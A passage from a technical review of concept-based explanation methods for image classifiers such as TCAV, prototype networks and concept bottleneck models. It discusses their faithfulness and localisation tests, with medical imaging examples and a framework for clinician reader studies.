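The other feature, "line", records whether a pleural line is visible, but the logit doesn't depend on it. A careful analyst chooses examples so that half the images in each set have a chest drain. The average features (line, drain) are (1, 0.5) for the concept images and (0, 0.5) for the others, and their difference is the vector (1, 0). This vector identifies pleural lines perfectly, so the first claim holds. The second claim fails because a step along the vector doesn't change the logit, so $S(x)$ is 0 for every image and the TCAV score is 0.

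A less careful analyst uses concept images and comparison images in which 80% and 20%, respectively, have a drain. The averages are now (1, 0.8) and (0, 0.2), which gives the vector (1, 0.6). This vector still identifies pleural lines perfectly, because images with a line score 1 or 1.6 along it and images without one score 0 or 0.6. But $S(x)$ is now 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for every image (before scaling the vector to length 1), so the TCAV score is 1. The analyst would report that the network relies on the pleural line, although it relies only on the drain.

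Removing the vector from the features doesn't expose the mistake. For an image with both a line and a drain, the removal lowers the logit from 2 to about −0.1 because it also removes much of the drain feature. Painting the line out of the X-ray leaves the logit at 2. Removing a direction from the features shows whether the classifier uses it, but checking that the direction is named correctly requires changing the image.

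### Checks on a concept vector

Analysts should first refit the concept vector with many comparison sets and check whether its TCAV scores differ clearly from those of vectors fitted to separate one set of random images from another. This check matters most in the last layer, where the logit is often a weighted sum of the features. $S(x)$ is then the same for every image, so any vector has a TCAV score of 0 or 1. A random vector scores 1 about half the time, so a single score of 1 means little. The faulty vector (1, 0.6) would pass this check if the comparison sets contained fewer drains than the concept images, because every refit would then have the same bias.

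Analysts also need to vary the concept images, for example by fitting separate vectors to two halves of the set or to images from two hospitals. If the vectors point in very different directions, the result depends on which images the analyst collected.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines three further properties of CAVs and shows how to check them on a medical imaging task.

- **Consistency across layers.** The paper derives conditions under which CAVs for the same concept disagree between layers, which helps explain why TCAV can support opposite conclusions about one network. An analyst should report several layers, chosen before seeing the scores.
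- **Entanglement.** One concept's vector may also respond to another concept. The most direct check uses images that have only one of the two. In the example, an X-ray with a drain but no line scores 0.6 along the faulty vector, whereas one with neither scores 0.
- **Dependence on position.** A CAV fitted to whole feature maps has a separate weight for each cell. Suppose a map has one cell per lung and every example shows the line on the left. The vector is then (1, 0), and an image with a line on the right, whose features are (0, 1), scores 0. Fitting separate vectors to left-sided and right-sided examples would reveal this.

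Elisha and colleagues average each vector over all cells so that it does not depend on position. The averaged vector therefore cannot represent a concept defined partly by its position, such as scarring at the base of the lung.

### Factorising features into parts

TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has thought of. Factorisation methods, such as CRAFT from 2023, instead look for patterns that recur in the features and leave the naming until later. Many use non-negative matrix factorisation. The analyst lists the features of every cell in a set of images as the rows of a matrix $A$, and approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

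$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each column of $W$ is a part, meaning a pattern of features, and the matching column of $U$ records how strongly the part appears in each cell. For three cells with three features each, the result might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first part has strengths of 2, 0 and 1 in the three cells. These values, arranged on the grid, are its heatmap. A person then looks at the images where the part is strongest and names it. If air pockets and drains always appear in the same cells in the same proportion, the method can describe both with one part, and naming the part after only one of them would be incomplete.

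A common check is to pass the reconstructed features $UW^\top$ through the rest of the network and see whether the predictions stay the same. If they do, the parts together retain enough information for the classifier's predictions, but this is little evidence about any single part. In the ImageNet comparison in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, the methods ICE and FACE both preserved more than 99% of predictions. Removing the top-ranked parts, however, gave deletion scores of 0.545 for ICE and 0.939 for FACE, where a higher score means more damage to the predictions.

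The analyst should remove parts one at a time and compare the effect with that of removing a random pattern of the same size. Repeating the factorisation with other images, starting values and numbers of parts shows which parts are stable. The analyst should also check each part's name on new images, because the same part can highlight a guitar's body in one photograph and its fretboard in another. The heatmaps are also limited by the coarse grid and wide receptive fields of the layer they come from.

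### Converting the network into a concept bottleneck

A post-hoc concept bottleneck keeps the trained network's features fixed and adds a small concept predictor and label predictor on top of them. Few hospitals have concept labels for their own images, so developers either fit concept vectors on a separate labeled collection, such as the everyday images in Broden, or use a vision-language model to identify the concepts in each image. The second method involves either measuring how well the image matches a phrase or running an object detector to search for what the phrase describes.

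The converted model has a new final stage, so it differs from the classifier the hospital already uses. An analyst should measure how often the two agree on individual images, including whether they make the same errors. Even full agreement would not show that the original classifier used the named concepts.

High class accuracy doesn't show that the concept scores mean anything either. In the two-feature example, take two arbitrary "concepts", $c_1 = \text{line} + \text{drain}$ and $c_2 = \text{line} - \text{drain}$. Neither has a sensible name, yet together they reproduce the original output exactly:

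$$1.5\,c_1 - 1.5\,c_2 - 1 = 3 \times \text{drain} - 1$$

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. If the features vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ or more random concept scores are enough to recover them, and so the original prediction. In their tests on photographs, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck as they added random concepts, and bottlenecks with real concept names did only marginally better than random ones of the same size. Every post-hoc bottleneck should therefore be compared with this random baseline.

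### What happened when the true concepts were known

The team then used Elements, a synthetic dataset introduced by *Explaining Explainability*, in which the true concepts are known. Each test image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, and the task has 36 classes. They trained the concept scores in eight ways and predicted the class from each set of scores with two classifiers. One was trained on the scores, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

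| Source of the concept training | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Single objects, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
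| Single objects, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Single objects, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Single objects, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, even the last, where the correct rule does barely better than guessing (0.03). Concept accuracy can also mislead. If every combination of shape, colour and texture is a class, there are at least ten concepts and each object has three of them, so answering "absent" for every concept would be right at least 70% of the time.

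Random mistakes in the labels did little harm because they averaged out in training, but consistent mistakes did more because they did not average out. In chest X-rays, a consistent mistake would be a vision-language model reporting a pleural line whenever it detects a drain. The team measures how consistent the mistakes are by correlating the label errors with the network's features, but this measure seems a poor guide for choosing a labelling model. It ranked Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP and DINOv3, although Grounding DINO did by far the worst under the correct rule. Computing it also requires true concept labels.

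Another of the team's checks needs no concept labels from the hospital. The analyst trains a simple classifier to tell the features of the concept-training images from those of the hospital's images. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimated difference between the two collections is

$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it never makes a mistake. On Elements, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss of concept accuracy between collections. A comparison of bird photographs with Broden gave a correlation above 0.85, though it involved only two datasets. A large difference between collections is good reason to distrust borrowed concept vectors, for instance when the examples of "irregular border" come from ordinary photographs and the network being explained takes magnified ones.

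Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores faithful if they match the true concepts, so their study tests whether concepts are named correctly more than whether the original classifier used them. Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, which are unlike plain shapes on a white background, so its result of 0.04 doesn't predict how it would do on X-rays. But X-rays are also unlike those photographs, so a developer who uses such labels should test them against a radiologist's.

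### ConceptSMILE's audit of two ways to extract concepts

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested concept scores for photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. It used ten images from each of four public datasets (HRF, APTOS 2019, ODIR-5K and IDRiD) and covered three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The two sets of scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed question about each concept.

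The team divided each photograph into about seven regions, blacked out 50 combinations of them and recorded how each concept score changed. They correlated the size of the change with how much of the concept's area they had hidden. The table gives these correlations, with those significant at the 5% level in bold.

| Concept | Model | HRF | APTOS | ODIR-5K | IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions | MedSAM | **0.62** | **0.54** | 0.41 | 0.49 |
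| Lesions | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Blood vessels | MedSAM | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Blood vessels | Qwen2.5-VL | **0.60** | **0.58** | **0.59** | **0.71** |
| Optic disc | MedSAM | **0.39** | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Optic disc | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Neither model is better for every concept, which supports the team's advice to audit concepts individually. The language model did well on vessels, but vessels run across most of the retina, so hiding almost any region hides some of them. A score that simply fell as more of the image turned black would also do well. The optic disc is a stricter test because it is small, and the language model's correlations for it were weak in all four datasets.

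The team also trained a second model to predict each change in score from the list of hidden regions. This model explained 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for the language model. These figures measure how predictable the scores are, but not whether they depend on the right part of the image, because a "lesion" score that followed a mark in the corner could also be perfectly predictable.

To test stability, the researchers added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much the explanation's regions overlapped with the original ones. The overlap was 0.96 to 0.98 for MedSAM's optic disc with a date added, but only 0.25 to 0.43 for its blood vessels with a logo added. Many of the published overlaps are 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 or 1.00, which are the possible values for two sets of five regions chosen from eight. If the explanations were such sets, two random ones would overlap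 by 0.47 on average, so 0.43 would be no sign of stability.

Some of the localisation results are unusable because nearly all the accuracy figures for the language model on HRF and APTOS repeat numbers from the paper's table of how predictable the scores are. The study is also small and did not include a disease classifier, so it can't show whether any classifier uses these concepts. The team wanted to include Google's Gemini, but the many altered images appeared to trigger the provider's usage restrictions, which is a practical obstacle to auditing commercial models.

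### What methods with named, located concepts measured

Two recent methods are meant to explain an existing classifier using concepts that each have a name and a location in the image. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* uses a language model to list 25 visual properties of each class. It then draws a small red circle at each position in an image and uses CLIP to measure how well the circled image matches each property. These values replace $U$ in the factorisation, and the method learns only $W$. To explain a new image, it fits the concept strengths to the network's own features.

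The paper tests whether the concepts matter to the classifier. On retinal photographs, the method's deletion score was 0.954, against 0.863 for the next-best method. On magnified photographs of skin, where its maps mostly surrounded the lesion, it scored only 0.418, though the other methods scored even lower. Learning $U$ in the usual way instead of taking it from CLIP reduced the deletion score on ImageNet from 0.902 to 0.507. The researchers conclude that language helps the method find directions the classifier uses, but they did not compare the maps with expert outlines or test the method with incorrect concept names. If maps for 25 irrelevant phrases gave a similar deletion score, the benefit would come from fixing the maps in advance rather than from what the phrases mean.

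*ConEx* uses an image-segmentation model to find properties suggested by GPT-4o. It fits a concept vector to the segments and combines the vector's map with a saliency map for the class. Elisha and colleagues report two new measures of vector quality. The first is the average similarity between a concept's vector and the features of new segments that show the concept, which was 0.68 for ResNet-50. Because this measure leaves out segments without the concept, a vector that responded to everything could also score well. The second measures how closely the vector aligns with the gradient of the class logit. Close alignment is evidence that the network uses the vector, but, as with TCAV, the result can mislead if the vector is named incorrectly.

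The best evidence that *ConEx* finds what the classifier uses comes from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove cleanly. *ConEx* scored 0.64 for highlighting only the important parts, against 0.61 for the next-best method. The researchers supplied the list of parts, so this test did not check the automatic naming. Their localisation test used outlines of whole objects, which can't show whether the map for "yellow beak" falls on the beak. In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the correct explanation out of five 72% of the time. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but not that the classifier relies on them.

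Both methods can also miss the shortcuts that an assessor most needs to find. A language model asked to describe a disease may not suggest a scanner marking, and *ConEx* is more likely to miss shortcuts outside the object because it selects concepts partly for how well they cover the object itself. Unnamed parts from an ordinary factorisation make these shortcuts easier to find, because a part that highlights the corner of every X-ray will stand out even if nobody thought to list it. Neither method yet gives reliable locations in transformers. *ConEx* makes its maps only for convolutional networks, and the other method's map for an elephant's "large ears" covered the whole head on a transformer.

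An assessor can test a concept's name by hiding it from specialists, showing them the regions where the concept scores highest, and asking them to choose the name from a list that includes plausible wrong answers. For a concept named "pleural line", the list might include "chest drain". If the specialists can't identify the concept, or if they choose a wrong answer, the name should not appear on the screen.

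## Building concept models that show where each concept was found

A developer whose concept model fails the locality tests can rebuild it so that each score comes with a location. Some designs compute the score from a map, so every score has a location. Others add a training loss that rewards well-placed scores, or first divide the image into regions using a segmenter, a separate program that outlines objects.

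Several of these designs share one calculation. At each cell of the last feature grid, the model takes a weighted sum of the features $F_{p,q}$, using the same weights $w_j$ everywhere. This gives a map for concept $j$, and the average of the map is the concept's score:

$$m_j(p,q) = w_j \cdot F_{p,q}, \qquad s_j = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q} m_j(p,q)$$

If the map for "pleural line visible" has four cells with the values 0.2, 0.2, 2.6 and 0.2, the score is their mean, 0.8, and the third cell contributes 81% of it. This breakdown is exact and needs no separate saliency method. But it doesn't show which pixels influenced each cell, and the third cell may still have responded to a chest drain elsewhere in the X-ray. To limit which pixels can affect a score, a developer has to use a network with a small receptive field, such as BagNet, or mask the image before the network processes it.

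### Part-prototype networks

ProtoPNet, the network introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. It works in four steps:

1. The network computes a grid of features, with one list of numbers per cell.
2. It measures the distance $d$ between each cell and each prototype, a learned list of numbers that belongs to one class. It converts the distance to a similarity, $\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.
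3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching cell.
4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the logit for each class. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the others.

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training image of the same class, so the software can show the user where the prototype came from. The prototypes have no names because training requires only class labels. A user who sees a bird's head next to another bird's head has to guess whether the network matched the colour, the shape or something else.

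Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to mammograms as IAIA-BL, which compares the edge of a breast mass with prototypes for different types of margin, such as spiculated (spiky), to estimate whether the mass is malignant. Radiologists marked the relevant pixels in some of the training images, and the training penalised prototypes that responded elsewhere. The team reported no loss of accuracy on margins compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data. Training with these marks teaches the network where to respond, which ProtoPNet's class labels can't do, but it doesn't shrink the network's receptive fields.

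### Why a prototype's box can be in the wrong place

To show a match, ProtoPNet's software stretches the small similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the top 10% of values. Those values can also depend on pixels outside the box, though a user naturally assumes that the network compared the contents of the box with the prototype. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that, among the networks researchers had evaluated, the lowest average receptive field was about 70% of the image.

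*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested what the similarity scores respond to. In the original bird photographs, ProtoPNet matched the bird's head to a prototype of a head. After the researchers added noise too faint for people to see, the network matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with very high similarity, and still named the correct species.

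Their other experiment is closer to a problem a hospital might have, where images from different sources could be compressed differently. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs of those species but much weaker ones in the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, and the displayed prototypes didn't reveal this. The paper illustrates both effects mainly with examples, so it doesn't establish how often they occur.

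Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the problem over the whole CUB test set. For each photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and altered only the pixels outside its box to weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the box, it would not change. In ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

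They also proposed a two-part remedy. An alignment loss penalises any difference between the similarity map of the full image and the map obtained when everything outside the highlighted area is blank. Masking augmentation covers random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise. The table compares standard training with the best combination for each of four prototype networks.

| Network | Similarity lost, standard | Similarity lost, remedy | Accuracy on unaltered images, standard | Accuracy on unaltered images, remedy |
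|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

The remedy nearly eliminates the effect in ProtoPNet without reducing accuracy, but does little for ProtoPool. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40%. Masking adds much less time, and on its own it reduced ProtoPNet's drop in similarity on birds to 5.0%. It had no effect on photographs of cars, where the alignment loss was necessary. Like the worst-case change of Raman and colleagues, this test uses deliberately damaging alterations, so a poor result is weak evidence about ordinary images. A good result means the match depends mostly on what is inside the box, but the box could still be on the wrong part of the bird.

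The box can also make a sound network look biased. According to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), 51.9% of the test patches that ProtoTree matched seemed to lie on the background when shown with the usual stretched maps, but 0.5% were actually irrelevant. The paper recommends tracing each similarity back through the network to the pixels, using either PRP or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. In an example from *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), removing the pixels that the stretched map ranked highest barely changed the similarity, while removing the 0.3% of the image that PRP ranked highest reduced it.

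Better tracing corrects the picture that the user sees without changing the network. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* instead introduces a model, PixPNet, that limits the receptive field and draws each box from the exact set of pixels that the matching cell can use. This gives the strongest guarantee of any prototype design here, but PixPNet has the same limitation as BagNet. If the receptive field is too small, a whole part no longer fits inside it.

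### SALF-CBM: a map for every named concept

*Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) presents SALF-CBM, a model whose concepts have both names and locations, whereas prototypes have only locations. A language model lists concepts for each class. CLIP then scores each concept at 7 × 7 positions on every training image, using the same red-circle method as in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. SALF-CBM learns to reproduce these scores as concept maps, using the weighted sum described above, and predicts the class from the pooled maps. The only human annotation it needs is class labels.

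The design barely affects accuracy. On ImageNet, SALF-CBM scored 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the original network. When each class could use only a few concepts, SALF-CBM scored 75.3%, compared with 72.0% for a label-free CBM without maps. On CUB, this restricted SALF-CBM and the label-free CBM both scored about 74%.

The evidence on location is less direct. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, the maps had an average IoU of 58.3%, against 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 55.8% for the best other method. However, the researchers replaced the concepts with phrases such as "an image of a goose" for this test, so it shows that the maps can find whole objects but not that a map for "orange beak" falls on the beak. In a user study, 25 people judged whether the images that most strongly activated a concept had something in common and whether the concept's name described it. SALF-CBM did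 clearly better than the original network, but the study did not test location. The main experiments do not include an occlusion test of the concept scores.

Two features of the training could cause problems in medicine. CLIP also processes the image outside the red circle, so it can give the edge of the lung a high value for "pleural line" because of a drain elsewhere. The circles are also large, with a radius of 32 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, which would be about 12 cm across on a 43 cm X-ray.

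SALF-CBM also lets a user change a concept in one part of the image. In one example, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. The researchers strengthened two concepts in the area around the lights, "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color", and the model then classified the image correctly. The second concept can't be seen in a still photograph, so no expert could draw a reference region for it. A developer who uses a language model to write the concept list should remove such concepts before testing locations.

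### Location encouraged by a training loss

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also computes a map for each concept, but adds a second branch that compares a summary of the whole image with each concept. An attention step combines the two to produce the concept scores. Training rewards correct classes and correct image-level concept labels, and an entropy loss encourages each position to respond to few concepts. None of these losses uses reference regions, so training favours selective maps but does not teach the model where each concept should appear. The whole-image summary also lets class information from anywhere in the image affect each concept score.

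The team tested how well the models locate concepts on RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs with outlines for 18 attributes such as "horns" and "tail". The table compares SL-CBM with CSS, an earlier concept model with the same kind of backbone.

| Measure on RIVAL-10 | SL-CBM | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 90.2% | 85.7% |
| Class accuracy | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| IoU of concept maps | 16.2% | 17.1% |
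| Share of the marked area inside the outline | 44.6% | 39.3% |
| IoU of class maps | 0.14% | 0.00% |

The paper claims that SL-CBM localises better, but its concept maps have slightly lower IoU than those of CSS. Its lead in the fourth row means that less of its marked area falls outside the outline, which a model can achieve by marking a smaller area. The comparison should have favoured SL-CBM, because the maps for CSS came from Grad-CAM, which often does poorly on transformers. The class maps score only 0.14%, so they barely overlap with the objects. Marking the entire image would score far more, so either the maps or the calculation is badly wrong.

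To test faithfulness, Zhang and colleagues kept the highlighted area, dimmed the rest and measured the change in the class probability. The average drop was 3.7% for SL-CBM and 7.3% for CSS, but about 0.6% for a post-hoc CBM whose concept maps had an IoU of at most 6.2%. A map that highlights nearly the whole image does well on this measure because very little gets dimmed. The team did not hide each concept's region and measure the concept's score, a test that would have shown whether the second branch bypasses the map. On CUB, correcting concepts by hand reduced SL-CBM's errors and increased those of the two other models. This is evidence for the design, but it doesn't show whether SL-CBM locates concepts correctly.

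LCBM, the patch-based model of Jeon and colleagues, uses a loss that directly addresses location. The model cuts the image into patches, and CLIP scores how well each patch matches each concept. These scores guide the training of one prototype per concept, so that the prototype for "black beak" resembles the features of patches that show black beaks. The model then uses Grad-CAM without its final ReLU to map how much each cell contributes to a concept's logit. The loss penalises any difference between this map and the map of similarities to the prototype. Unlike the prototype model of Huang and colleagues, LCBM does not require human concept labels.

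LCBM averages its features and then applies a single weighted sum, so the cells' contributions add up to the concept's logit, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributed, as in SALF-CBM. But the team also measured localisation with Grad-CAM, the kind of map that LCBM's loss had trained.

The team also tested three datasets besides skin images. The table compares the results with those of the label-free CBM. "Part found" is the share of concepts whose marked area included the right part. The last two columns give the concept score that remained after the team blacked out that part.

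| Dataset | Part found, LCBM | Part found, label-free | IoU, LCBM | IoU, label-free | Score left, LCBM | Score left, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72.4% | 65.3% | 29.7% | 28.3% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet animals | 82.4% | 56.9% | 28.6% | 26.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% |
| Cars | 71.6% | 38.3% | 30.4% | 18.2% | 82.1% | – |

For animals, LCBM found the part far more often than the label-free CBM, but its IoU was barely higher. This is probably because its marks were larger, and a larger mark is more likely to include the right point. LCBM's marks covered 70% of the average reference box, against 41% for the label-free CBM. Together with the IoU figures, this implies that LCBM's marks were roughly twice as large. For cars, the IoU also rose substantially, so larger marks alone don't explain that improvement.

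Blacking out the right part lowers LCBM's scores more than it lowers the other model's, but about four-fifths or more of each score remains. The training loss has made the scores depend more on the named part, but not mainly on it. As with the skin images, the team had no control patch. LCBM's accuracy on bird species was 75.2%, between the label-free CBM (73.2%) and VLG-CBM (76.5%).

Akter and colleagues tested a loss that keeps heatmaps consistent under flips and crops. This kind of loss is an even weaker guide to location, because a heatmap can stay consistent while highlighting the wrong place.

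### Location from an outside segmenter

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, divide the image before classifying it. CLIP selects the concepts that best match the image, the object detector Grounding DINO draws a box for each, and the segmenter SAM turns each box into an outline. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, then processes each segment separately with the rest of the image masked out. It computes concept scores for each segment, converts them to a class score $g_{i,y}$ for segment $i$ and class $y$, and adds these up using attention weights:

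$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\, g_{i,y}$$

Suppose the head of a bird has a weight of 0.5 and a class score of 4, the wing has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 3, and the water behind the bird has a weight of 0.2 and a score of 1. Multiplying each weight by its score gives contributions of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to a logit of 3.1. The explanation on the screen lists each concept with its contribution.

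Masking first has an advantage over the designs above, because the concept scores for the head can't depend on the colour of the water. The rest of the image still affects which segments the outside programs propose, and because the attention weights must add up to 1, an extra segment can reduce the head's contribution even if the head is unchanged. A mistake in the outline can also affect the scores. If a chest drain ends inside an air pocket and the segmenter puts both in one segment, the concept scores can still come from the drain.

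To test faithfulness on CUB, the team removed segments in order of importance by setting their features to zero. Removing the top five changed the predicted species in 22.2% of images, compared with 17.6% when CLIP ranked the segments and 6.9% when the order was random. Keeping only the top segment preserved the prediction in 90.5% of images, but keeping a random segment of the same size preserved it in 83.3%. Many segments therefore seem to hold much the same information. Some may overlap, so removing one segment's features could leave the same pixels available through another. Hiding the pixels would be a stricter test.

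This test also provides little evidence about concepts, because ranking the segments by attention alone gave nearly identical curves. When the team compared the named concepts with CUB's attribute labels, the average precision was 18.4%, against 11.2% for random attributes and 17.1% for a control that relied on attention. Localisation was 56.0%, far above the 4.4% for a random pixel but almost the same as the 55.9% for CLIP's ranking of the segments. The outside programs thus supply nearly all of the localisation. They were trained mostly on everyday images, so a hospital would need a segmenter that works on its own scans.

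Eisenberg and colleagues also tested for a shortcut with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds so that the background usually predicts the type of bird. The table gives accuracy overall and for the worst combination of bird and background.

| Model | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| SALF-CBM, as rebuilt by the team | 78.9% | 65.1% |
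| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| DFR, a training method against shortcuts, without concepts | 94.2% | 92.9% |

Segments help, but less than the comparison with SALF-CBM suggests. In a separate experiment, a version of SEG-MIL-CBM that treated the whole image as a single segment reached 68.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 71.3% for the full model. Background segments still reduced accuracy in the full model. On 1,000 test images, worst-group accuracy was 70.5% with all the segments and 78.1% with only the foreground.

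### Labels needed and tests still missing

| Design | Labels for training | Reference for location | How testers changed the image or features | Still to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Class | None in the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues | Altered pixels outside the box | Whether the box is on the same part as the prototype |
| SALF-CBM | Class | Outlines of whole objects | Edited concept maps in single examples | Locations of part concepts; occlusion |
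| SL-CBM | Class and concepts | Outlines of attributes | Kept only the highlighted area | Concept scores with the concept's region hidden |
| LCBM | Class | Points and boxes on parts or lesions | Blacked out the part or lesion | The same, with a control patch |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | Class | Points on bird parts | Set segment features to zero | Hiding the pixels; medical segmenters |

For a medical concept with a small, clear region, a developer who has expert outlines could mask the image first or limit the receptive field. For a concept that needs a wide view, such as the shape of a large lesion, a loss may be the only practical choice, and the developer would have to rely on occlusion tests to check whether it worked. All the designs need reference regions for testing, even if they need none for training.

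### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) is the best-known argument for building explanations into a model. Rudin, who also helped develop ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL, points out that a separate explanation can't match a model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, a user doesn't know which ones. A saliency map also shows which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. Rudin disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, and suggests that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

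The accuracy results partly support this. SALF-CBM matched the original network's accuracy on ImageNet, and the remedy for ProtoPNet did not reduce accuracy. On Waterbirds, however, DFR was 21 points more accurate than SEG-MIL-CBM for the worst group. If that group were patients without a chest drain, it would be hard to justify choosing the model with the better explanation. Rudin's rule would not require that choice, since the two models don't perform equally well.

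The faithfulness results challenge Rudin's position more. In all these designs, the interpretable calculation starts from a deep network's features. ProtoPNet shows how it adds up similarities, but the box on the screen is a separate explanation of where a feature came from, and it can be wrong in the way Rudin warns about. In the JPEG experiment, a user could have followed every step from prototypes to species without learning that the network relied on compression.

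A defender of Rudin could reply that an ordinary network with a Grad-CAM map has the same wide receptive fields and no exact account of its cells either. A built-in design gives the tester a specific claim to check, such as "this match depends on this box", and Sacha and colleagues measured that claim and then trained the network to satisfy it. This is a good reason to prefer such a model when its accuracy is equal, but the model still needs to be tested. Among the four concept bottlenecks in the table, only LCBM has an occlusion test on medical images, the skin test in which about two-thirds of its concept scores remained.

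## Testing whether located explanations help the people who use them

Suppose a classifier reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray and draws a box around a cloudy patch at the base of the right lung. The patch is real, and hiding it lowers the pneumonia score, so the explanation is well placed and faithful. But the patch is a partly collapsed piece of lung, and the patient doesn't have pneumonia. The doctor looks straight at the boxed patch and accepts the diagnosis, when she might otherwise have searched the whole image and considered both conditions. This explanation would pass every test described so far, because those tests check the model but not how its output affects the person reading it.

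A box can also draw attention away from a second finding elsewhere, and a coloured overlay can cover what the doctor needs to see. A reader study can detect such harm by having clinicians diagnose images under different conditions and comparing their diagnoses with the truth.

### Three conditions and two kinds of image

A study of located explanations needs readings without AI, with only the AI's answer, and with the answer plus the explanation. Without the answer-only readings, nobody can tell whether a benefit came from the explanation or the answer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), for example, two radiologists interpreted ten CT scans alone and then reviewed the same scans with an AI's report and reasoning text. Any improvement could have come from the report, the reasoning or the second look. An answer alone can help. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*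 (2025) found that radiologists were more accurate when an AI had filled in their chest X-ray reports in advance.

Researchers should also separate the images the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. They should split the unaided readings the same way, because images the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The table gives invented accuracies for clinicians.

| Images | No AI | AI's answer | Answer and explanation |
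|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 82% | 90% | 95% |
| AI wrong | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| All, if the AI is wrong on 10% | 80.8% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| All, if the AI is wrong on 25% | 79.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| All, if the AI is wrong on 40% | 77.2% | 74.0% | 71.0% |

If $e$ is the AI's error rate, the overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,A_{\text{right}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

With an error rate of 10%, the explanation raises average accuracy by 3 points, although clinicians now get only 35% of the AI's errors right, half as many as they would alone. If the explanation adds $g$ points when the AI is right and costs $h$ points when it is wrong, it raises the average only if

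$$e < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

Here the limit is 5 / (5 + 15) = 25%.

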